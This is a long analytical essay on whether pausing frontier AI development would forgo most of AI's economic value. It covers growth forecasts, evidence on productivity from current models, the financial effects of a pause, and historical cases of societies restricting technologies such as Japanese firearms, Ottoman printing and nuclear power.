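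A training cap might restrict robotics less than a limit on chips would. A developer could train a robot controller with 3 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Depending on how a law defined training, the computation for running the simulator might not count towards the cap, but a limit on chips would affect it either way. The MIRI draft also encourages research on robots for specific tasks, but a general-purpose household robot doesn't clearly qualify.

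Bayesian Investor likewise thinks that robots no longer depend on new insights and their software mainly needs more computing power and data. This view helps the case for a pause less than it might seem to, because many pause proposals restrict computing power.

A pause could even bring some robots to market sooner. The optimistic commenter noted that as long as general-purpose AI is improving quickly, manufacturers have a reason to wait a year or two before committing to a design, because newer models may learn new kinds of work faster. If models stopped improving, that reason would disappear.

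It is still reasonable to accept that today's models cannot replace human labour in general. But some of what robots and software lack may be better hardware, more data and time for firms to adapt, and a frontier pause would still allow much of that work. How much labour existing models could replace depends partly on how firms are adopting them, which requires separate evidence.

### Whether people could have the gains from narrower tools

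Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that tools that assist workers can never match systems that replace them. In their example, a better vacuum cleaner still needs someone in the room to use it, while an autonomous robot does not, so a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil all work at Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

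Barnett and colleagues also argue that nobody can prevent full automation. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Societies can do without nuclear power because they have coal, gas and dams, but many countries built or stockpiled nuclear weapons because nothing else was nearly as powerful. They think AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect, and that any country that refused it would quickly fall far behind.

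Barnett suggested in the earlier essay on indefinite pauses that a country that broke a pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If everyone else grew at 3 percent a year, a country with a quarter of the world's output would need to grow at about 15 percent a year, and one with a hundredth of it at more than 60 percent. So even on very optimistic assumptions, only a large economy is likely to do this in ten years.

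The evidence from inventions supports a weaker conclusion than inevitability. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If models follow the supply of computing power this closely, governments could probably delay them by restricting that supply. The essay itself says that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

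In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025) replies that people can steer the order in which technologies arrive. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models aligned to individual users, so he too has a business interest in the outcome. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. His main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it became cheap as manufacturers gained experience. He also argues that the AI industry exists partly because of choices that did not maximise profit, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer and the donations that started OpenAI.

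Drago argues that Mechanize's claim cannot be tested, because if a society develops a technology late or never, a determinist can always say that the technology did not offer a decisive advantage.

He is right that societies have had more choice over technology than Mechanize allows, but renewable energy is a better precedent for building an alternative to a technology than for halting one. It also fits Mechanize's rule that societies can restrict a technology when they have a good substitute. The dispute therefore still depends on whether anything could substitute for general-purpose AI that replaces workers.

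Drago proposes combining powerful narrow AI, which he compares to building an AlphaFold for everything, with personal models and computing power spread among many owners. He thinks this could cure cancer and bring explosive growth, though he calls both his vision and Mechanize's extraordinarily speculative. Parts of his proposal would conflict with a pause, because he favours open models and distributed training, both of which make a cap harder to enforce.

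His hope of explosive growth is also hard to reconcile with the economics of bottlenecks. If tools keep a person in every job, that person limits how much output can grow, so people would probably have to settle for large gains in particular fields.

Medicine is the most promising of these fields, but critics often cite medical benefits that a pause would not clearly prevent. *Stop the AI Pause*, an R Street Institute op-ed against the 2023 open letter, warned of losing early detection of strokes and cancers and better control of nuclear reactors. Specialised systems can do much of this work, and the letter asked laboratories to pause only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. However, few scientific problems come with as much reliable data as AlphaFold had. That specialised system learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty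 years. Where such data is lacking, a general-purpose model that can read the literature and plan experiments may be more useful.

### Forgone, or only postponed

Someone who accepts all three premises can still resist the conclusion by distinguishing future gains from uses people already rely on. If a government switched off the AI that a clinic uses to read scans, doctors would have to reorganise their work and some patients might be harmed at once, whereas the clinic would carry on as before if the government prevented a better system from being built. This difference affects how disruptive a pause would be and how strongly voters would resist it. But it does not make the unbuilt system less valuable, because someone who dies because a treatment came too late loses as much as someone who dies because a government withdrew it.

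A pause could also harm existing uses indirectly. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that the data centre moratorium Sanders proposed in March 2026 would crash the AI market. A training cap would probably hurt companies less than a construction ban, because they could still expand to serve customers and would save the cost of ever-larger training runs. But investors who had paid for future models would lose money, and some companies might struggle to keep existing services running.

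Supporters of a pause can reply that a delay is not a permanent loss. Mechanize's determinism supports this reply, because if full automation is inevitable, a pause can only postpone it. Suppose growth would jump to 20 percent a year without a pause, but a pause holds it at 2 percent for ten years first. People would then reach each level of income about nine years later.

A nine-year delay could decide whether some people alive now live long enough to benefit from AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) supports faster development largely because he expects it to bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of living people. He added in an online discussion that if AI came many years late, many of his relatives, like most people's, would probably die before AI-assisted cures arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so if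 better AI led to treatments that prevented one death in a hundred, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether that proportion is realistic, and some of the treatments might come from specialised systems that a pause would allow.

A pause that reliably ends after a year or two would therefore not forgo most of the value. Whether a pause lasting decades would do so depends mainly on the growth forecast. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, a thirty-year pause would cost people most of the income they could have had. If machines keep improving only at their historical average rate, growth would stay below 3 percent until at least 2075 even without a pause, and the loss would be some fraction of ordinary growth.

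## How much today's AI is worth without better models

Estimating what a pause would forgo requires both a growth forecast and an estimate of how much people could still gain from models that had stopped improving. Few researchers have attempted the second estimate. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to define the question and notes that the writer has seen no great analysis of it. In its scenario, anyone can download today's leading models, and each team may retrain them every year with about a hundredth of the original compute. Companies could still build better software around the models, run them more cheaply and reorganise work to suit them.

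No country has tried this, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from older technologies, from how people use AI now, and from studies of people doing the same kind of work with different models.

### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known reason to expect large gains from frozen models is the precedent of electricity, which was slow to benefit American factories. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when economists could not explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

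Edison began supplying electricity to customers in New York in 1882. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital then grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Thirty years of growth at 1 percent add about 35 percent, whereas the 1920s alone added 76 percent. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly four fifths.

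Factories built for steam had long rotating shafts that carried power to the machines. Replacing a sound building did not pay, so owners often just added electric motors to turn sections of shafting, and gained little. In the 1920s they built new factories in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts, the buildings could be light and have a single storey, and managers could arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials and alter one department without stopping the rest.

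Electricity had done little for factory productivity by 1910. Much of the later gain came from rearranging factories around technology that already existed, and supporters of a pause expect companies to reorganize around today's AI in the same way.

But David and Wright warn against explaining the whole surge this way. Between 1910 and 1920 power companies built larger stations and joined them into regional networks, which made electricity cheaper. Industrial wages also rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices after mass immigration from Europe ended, so employers had more reason to use labour well. If generating technology had been frozen in 1900, factories would probably have gained less.

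### Use and output in late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, most American businesses still don't use AI. About a quarter do, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau surveys reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on profits, no more than before. All three surveys rely on self-reports, and a firm can count as a user when one employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

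Using national statistics, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

Figures for AI's contribution to GDP can mislead here because they mostly measure what companies spend on building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the surge in data-centre investment that began in mid-2024. The extra investment reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three quarters of it went on imports, so it raised GDP by only 0.3 percent. Adding the stock market boom, which led shareholders to spend more, brings the figure to 0.6 percent. The estimate excludes any gains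 from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*, reported a much larger-sounding estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment and shareholders' spending drive a third of American growth. With growth at 2.2 percent, a third is only about 0.7 percentage points, and the estimate also measures spending.

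The most detailed evidence on output comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have used AI without leaving a trace. Those who adopted every kind of AI tool recorded 180 percent more sets of code changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases, which are finished versions that other people can install.

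Most of the extra code got stuck at stages where people still had to review it, combine it or decide what to publish. Even the extra releases may have been worth little. The number of new apps increased in some of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

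### Why firms might use so little AI

Suppose an insurer tries a model on its claims, finds that it misreads one in thirty, and drops it because checking every answer costs more than the model saves. One explanation is that the insurer has not yet learned to use the model well. It could connect the model to its records and have it settle simple claims and send doubtful ones to staff. The other is that the model is not good enough, and that the insurer will adopt AI when a model misreads one claim in three thousand.

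Both explanations fit the survey answers. If organisations are the obstacle, use and profits would keep rising for years during a freeze. If the models are the obstacle, use would level off once it had reached the firms for which present models are good enough.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but argue that how quickly people and institutions change will limit its effects more than how quickly models improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would start from that constraint and ask how to make testing faster.

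If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a year's pause would sacrifice less than forecasts of capability suggest, because people could not have put the better models to full use straight away. But slow institutions also limit the use of today's models, so we cannot infer from this how much a frozen model would eventually be worth. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They do not propose a freeze, and they object to treating a slowdown as the main way to keep society safe.

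A Semafor columnist, discussing a plan to pause development for a couple of years, wrote that even if frontier work stopped today, current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. That may be true, but it is a prediction rather than a measurement.

Slow organisations are less likely to explain why recent results in mathematics didn't come sooner. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This work didn't require rebuilding factories or retraining workers, and mathematicians could already put open problems to earlier models, so most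 of the new results probably came from a better model rather than better use of an old one.

Proofs suit AI unusually well because people or software can check them. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such work and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The model itself is still an obstacle in that kind of work, so a laboratory that reorganised around today's agents might gain little.

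### The same work with different models

Researchers can better separate the two explanations by giving comparable people different models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and ranged from analysing an experiment to preparing slides. Experienced professionals graded the results.

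Having any model raised people's basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, because they finished sooner for the same fee. A model released one year later cut task time by a further 8 percent, enough to do about 9 percent more work in an hour. At that rate, a model would have to be about seven years newer to raise basic earnings per minute by another 81 percent.

The benefit of newer models may be smaller than 8 percent a year. Merali's analysis assigned workers without AI a model release date of November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. Some of the apparent gain from newer models could therefore come from having any model at all.

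Other features of the experiment make newer models look less useful than they are. Participants used a plain chat window with few tools, so models that can work alone for hours had little chance to do so. Merali found that the quality of what the models produced by themselves rose steadily with training compute, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat from one generation to the next, perhaps because people stopped once the work seemed good enough. An employer who let the model finish the job might gain much more from a newer one.

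The effect of more training compute also differs between jobs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, found that ten times as much training compute made them 12.3 percent faster and improved their grades. For consultants, analysts and managers, the same increase cut the time taken by 6.3 percent.

Demirer and colleagues studied a coding tool during a period that resembled a small freeze on better models. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, launched in June 2022, and as far as they know its underlying model did not change until the following February. Early users quickly became more productive, then saw no further gains during the rest of 2022. The study also covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits code alongside the developer. Its early users' gains declined and then settled while Opus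 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the increase.

This is good evidence that individual programmers soon exhaust the easy gains from a fixed model. It is weaker evidence about companies, because half a year is too short to redesign how a firm builds software. Redesigning factories took decades. Anthropic may also have improved the program around the model during the same months.

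Copilot's original suggestions raised software releases by about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for developers who had also adopted agents. This suggests that if coding tools had stayed as they were in 2022, these developers would have kept roughly a third of the gain in releases and less than a quarter of the gain in code changes. These figures cannot show how much we would lose from a freeze in 2026, because the next generation of tools could add more or less than the last.

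### Estimates that hold the models fixed

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* comes close to describing a world with frozen models, because it assumes that the models never improve and that everyone adopts AI over ten years. Anthropic had its Claude model read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude's estimates averaged about 90 minutes per task, with AI saving about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers then weighted the savings by how much time American workers spend on each kind of task and what they earn.

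On those assumptions, today's models alone would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate. By the end of the decade, productivity would be nearly 20 percent higher than otherwise.

The figure is probably too high for the models of that time. It came from Claude's estimates of its own usefulness, which could not account for the time people spent checking or correcting its work after a conversation ended. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller time savings, including 56, 26 and 14 percent, and that some found a loss of time. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a blog post by the technology firm Gend, reports that Anthropic later lowered the estimate to about 1 percentage point a year after allowing for tasks on which the model fails. That would still add more than 10 percent over ten years. Today's models are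 considerably better, so a freeze now would start from a higher level.

Other researchers get very different results. Wachter cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output relative to both labour and capital, by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. Anthropic's original calculation implies about 11 percent on the same measure. Merali estimates that American productivity could rise by about 20 percent over a decade if models keep improving, which is almost exactly the gain Anthropic calculated without any further improvement.

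The two calculations use different tasks and measure time savings differently, and those choices affect the result more than whether the models improve, so the match doesn't show that better models add nothing. There is also no agreed forecast to subtract from. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent.

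More data from ordinary businesses may not show how much today's AI is worth without better models. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists treat the growth of capabilities and the speed of diffusion as separate unknowns, and expect the next year or two to indicate which path the economy is on. But as long as companies release better models every few months, a firm that uses more AI this year than last may have learned to use it or may have a better model. To distinguish these effects, researchers could keep some departments of a large company on an old model for several years while others upgrade. Merali's experiment makes this kind of comparison, but each task lasts less than an hour, which leaves no time to reorganise work.

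### Prices and investment under a freeze

Frozen models could become more useful just by getting cheaper, as electricity did. Prices for a fixed level of capability would probably keep falling under a cap on training alone, because engineers could still build small models that match older large ones. They would fall more slowly under a treaty like MIRI's, which also restricts research and better chips.

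A pause would also free up the computers that companies now use for training. If a company spends half its computing power on training and has to cut that by 90 percent, it can nearly double the share it uses for inference, from 50 to 95 percent. Prices would fall as companies competed to fill the spare machines, but the drop would happen only once. Building fewer data centres could also make some parts cheaper, since Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips.

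The companies that own the machines would be worse off. Van Nieuwerburgh (*Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026) reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It should exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than their operations bring in, and the companies increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money. Van Nieuwerburgh projects total investment of $10.3 trillion in American data centres and related power supply between 2025 and 2032.

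Investors spending on this scale seem to expect much more than today's models can deliver. Wachter uses a model of rare productivity booms to estimate that the latest investments would just break even if productivity rose by a factor of about 2.7. A gain of 10 or 20 percent from frozen models would fall far short. Some data centres would still pay for themselves by serving existing models to new customers, and their equipment might go out of date more slowly, but many planned data centres would probably no longer be needed.

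How badly this would hurt everyone else is less clear. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, well short of a recession. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, roughly calculates that if share prices in general fell from 40 times earnings to 30, households would lose $10 trillion of wealth and spend about $200 billion less, or some 0.65 percent of GDP.

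These losses are much smaller than "collapse" suggests. But Furman models a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, and a real bust could be worse if companies defaulted on the debts that Van Nieuwerburgh describes. Either way, these are mostly adjustment costs that would come early and then fade, unlike the loss from not building better models.

### A published estimate of what a pause would cost

Bayesian Investor, the blogger who predicted growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, has estimated how a pause would affect share prices, partly to guide personal investments in AI. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) describes a scenario in which an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. During those two years, models improve at a fifth of the unregulated rate, and spending on training falls by 90 percent. Afterwards, models improve at half the unregulated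 rate.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. Frontier AI companies immediately lose 69 percent of their value. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent at first but recover almost all of it within a year. The pause also benefits borrowers, because interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent instead of 11.

The table gives the immediate fall in the S&P 500 when Bayesian Investor changes one assumption at a time.

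| Assumption | Mildest case | Middle case | Harshest case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training runs (0.25, 0.5 or 0.8) | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| How central AI is to economic growth (0.4, 0.7 or 0.95) | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| Speed of progress after the pause, relative to no regulation (75, 50 or 30 percent) | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (1, 2 or 4 years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

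The length of the pause makes surprisingly little difference to the estimate, probably because regulation keeps slowing AI long after the pause ends. Bayesian Investor also assumes that markets would briefly overreact. So the estimate reflects both the two-year delay and a decade of slower progress after it.

The first row of the table gives the share of AI's near-term value that depends on new training runs, which supporters and critics of a pause disagree about. Bayesian Investor has to assume a figure for this share and chooses about half for the middle case. Because the calculation starts from that assumption, its results cannot support it.

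The baseline also assumes extreme growth. Without a pause, the fastest-growing part of the AI industry takes in $200 trillion in 2040, well above today's world output. With the pause, it takes in $26 trillion. If AI were expected to grow more slowly, the estimated loss would be smaller. Even with the pause, AI revenue falls by only 2 percent in 2028 and rises by 33 percent in 2029, as companies sell more use of existing models.

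One reader objected that the post seems to confuse the market with the economy. The objection is fair about the public's losses, because share prices reflect what owners expect to earn. A pause that made inference cheap could hurt data centre owners while helping their customers.

### Whether waiting makes a pause harder

Bayesian Investor expects the losses to create moderate political pressure to weaken a pause. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues more broadly that stopping AI becomes costlier as AI accounts for more of economic growth.

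If every hospital came to rely on language models, withdrawing them would become harder, but limiting new models might not, because the hospitals could keep the ones they had and perhaps pay less for them.

Investors, lenders and many people with ordinary savings depend on models that do not exist yet. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. A pause in 2032, after the spending that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, would probably leave people with far better models than a pause now, but the government would also face many more creditors who depended on even better models to be repaid.

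## Historical cases of rejecting a whole technology

If pausing AI scaling would give up most of what machine learning offers, as critics of a pause say, the relevant precedents are societies that rejected a whole technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, looked for such societies and found almost none. In *The Coming Wave*, he and Bhaskar write that nearly every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. They treat AI as part of a new wave that follows 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, according to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

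*Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) gives two examples of technologies that spread widely from a small start. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing his first, but the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons, which no army has used since 1945, "a very partial and uneasy exception" because thousands of warheads remain deployed, more countries want them, and there have been many accidents and near misses.

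Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down technologies at any stage of their development or deployment. This would include a cap on how capable models may become. But his historical evidence concerns only whether technologies spread, not whether anyone limited their performance. By that measure, AI would still look uncontained if a training cap held for fifty years while everyone came to use the permitted models.

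People who compile lists of rejected technologies start from technologies that succeeded. Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that technologies nobody built tend to end up as obscure footnotes.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a society that gave up a powerful technology. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths were soon making large numbers of them for the country's civil wars. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, restricted gunmaking to a few licensed towns and ordered fewer and fewer guns, until warriors had largely gone back to the sword. Maas's essay lists this as a 250-year ban.

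Historians have corrected much of this story. The shoguns regulated guns but never banned them outright, and regional lords kept guns in their arsenals. The historian David Howell found that villagers owned many too, mainly to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. Warriors also had less use for guns, because Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries after 1638.

Japan kept making guns but mostly stopped improving them. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese smiths were still making matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned long before. The best-known case of rejecting a technology was closer to a long freeze on its performance, and peace probably did more than any law to cause it. Swords, spears and bows were adequate substitutes as long as Japan faced no enemy with better guns.

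### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Ottoman printing is a closer match for AI, because printing is on the economists' list of 24 general-purpose technologies. Suleyman cites the Ottoman case as an example of failed containment. In the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485 on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Ottoman Turkish was written in that script, and Istanbul had no authorised press for it until Sultan Ahmed III permitted one in 1727. Scribes copied books instead.

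The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. The historian Kathryn Schwartz searched for the decrees said to have imposed it and found only two surviving decrees about printing, neither of them a ban. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold printed Arabic books in the empire, and the other, from 1727, permitted printing. *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (Blair, 2023) recounts how she traced the story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. In a passage quoted in *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Schwartz argues that the claim grew out of European scholars' attempts to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

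Others think that printing was severely restricted even if the famous decrees are a legend. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, cite the 1727 decree, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. They also note that Jewish immigrants had opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians in the 1560s, so the city did not lack the skills. The absence of the decrees is weak evidence either way, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, concludes that there was a ban in practice.

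But Pearse also quotes Count Luigi Marsigli, who lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war in the late seventeenth century. Marsigli denied that printing was illegal and wrote that the Turks did not print because they wanted to protect the livelihoods of Constantinople's copyists, whose number he put at 90,000. Christians in Aleppo were also printing in Arabic by 1706, two decades before the sultan gave permission.

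Some restriction on printing probably existed, but the slow start after 1727 suggests that it was not the only obstacle. Weak demand and the copyists' interests seem to have mattered too. The 1727 permission excluded books on Islamic law and theology, which might have sold best. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) describes gaps in the press's work after its founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, died in 1747. The religious scholars whom earlier historians blamed for opposing printing were among those who revived it. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

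Coşgel and colleagues also offer a model of why a ruler might refuse a technology that would make the country richer. Sultans relied on religious authorities to persuade people to pay taxes, and printed books threatened those authorities' control over knowledge. In the model, the ruler's revenue is proportional to

θ × e^(γθ)

where θ is how many times larger the permitted uses of the technology make the country's output, and γ measures their effect on the ruler's legitimacy. If the technology undermines legitimacy, γ is negative and revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. Suppose that unrestricted printing would multiply output by four, and that γ is −0.5. The sultan does best by allowing only the uses that double output, which raises his revenue by 21 percent. Unrestricted printing would leave him with 11 percent less than no printing at all. (Printing would not really have quadrupled output. The numbers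 only illustrate the mechanism.)

The same sultans adopted guns quickly because guns strengthened the army and the treasury. This fits the argument by Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize that states rarely refuse a technology when rivals could use it against them. It also makes the history of printing a limited guide to AI, since governments today expect AI to increase their revenue and military power.

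### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest modern case of a country giving up a technology it relied on. The government agreed with power companies in 2000 to close the country's reactors, later postponed the closures, and then brought them forward again after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Nuclear power had supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity, and the country replaced it with wind and solar power, fossil fuels and imports. Estimates of the cost range from €18 billion to €250 billion.

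Even Germany did not give up everything that depends on nuclear fission. It still has a research reactor, and a plant at Gronau enriches uranium for power stations abroad.

The United States never decided to abandon nuclear power, but its power companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines why and estimates that safety regulation made plants ten times as expensive to build. Power companies used coal and gas instead. The existing reactors kept running and still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. Their operators also learned to use them better, raising a typical reactor's output from less than 60 percent of its maximum in 1980 to more than 90 percent now.

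The slowdown in American reactor construction is a better precedent for a frontier pause than for forgoing machine learning, because Americans kept the technology they had and did without what would have come next. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, so the slowdown in construction also slowed progress. A training cap would instead limit progress directly and leave companies free to deploy the models they already have.

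European governments have restricted the growing of genetically modified crops, but they allow imports of those crops and other uses of genetic engineering. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, after food scares such as mad cow disease had damaged public trust in regulators. Since 2015 each member country has been able to ban cultivation on its territory, and most have done so for at least part of it. Farmers plant conventional varieties instead, and the only modified crop they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But they feed their animals large amounts of imported soya, most of it genetically modified, and European patients inject insulin made by modified microbes.

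### Two collections of restraint

AI Impacts and Maas have each looked for technologies that people had good reason to pursue but did not. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen candidates and reports Jeffrey Heninger's detailed research on three of them. The candidates include geoengineering, which here mainly means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

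| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held back | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries and global organisations | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Some countries | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone | Drug companies and research ethics boards | 1974 |

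These sums are large, but whether they are comparable to the loss from an AI pause depends on the growth forecast for AI. World output is well over $100 trillion a year. If better AI would add one percentage point a year to growth, a ten-year pause would leave annual output about a tenth lower, a loss slightly above the top of the geoengineering range. If better AI would raise growth from 2 to 20 percent, the same pause would leave annual output lower by about five times today's total, or more than $500 trillion, and nobody has turned down gains on that scale.

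The geoengineering figure also overstates how much benefit anyone has refused so far, because most of it lies decades away. The particles would cool the planet within months or years, so governments can still change their minds. The world has not rejected challenge trials either. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, and for COVID-19, drug companies could use ordinary trials instead, although these took longer.

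AI Impacts' own main doubt is about who would have received the money. An earlier COVID vaccine would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by selling it two months sooner. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no power company can charge for. As with the sultan in the printing model, people find it much easier to refuse a large gain when most of it would go to someone else.

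Regulators have a similar incentive. They get the blame for approving something harmful, but little blame for the benefits lost when they refuse. For the same reason, a licensing body for AI might well hold back far more than its founders intended, as American nuclear regulators arguably did. But AI developers expect to keep much of the value of better models, so they have stronger reasons to resist restrictions than most of the companies in these cases had.

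Even a small group can hold a technology back. A taboo among climate scientists kept geoengineering research rare for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work for AI, because so many researchers have already built careers in the field.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives a longer list with more unusual cases. The United States abandoned a plan to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit to protect its radio communications. Edward Teller designed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered ended without a bomb. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament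 had banned the mills.

Nearly all these entries are weapons, vehicles or machines with a single purpose. The few exceptions concern computing. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early attempt at something like the internet, but the Soviet Union went on using computers. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Maas also mentions that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early funding and hardware favoured a different approach. That may be the nearest precedent for going without machine learning, but nobody chose it to avoid danger.

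The collections support Suleyman on this point. In the extracts in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, he accepts that there have been partial successes, such as phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but says they were limited to "highly specific technologies". Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI’s Wave*, think historians would find his picture of technological waves simplistic, but they quote without objection his prediction that AI will be much harder to contain than a "single-task technology".

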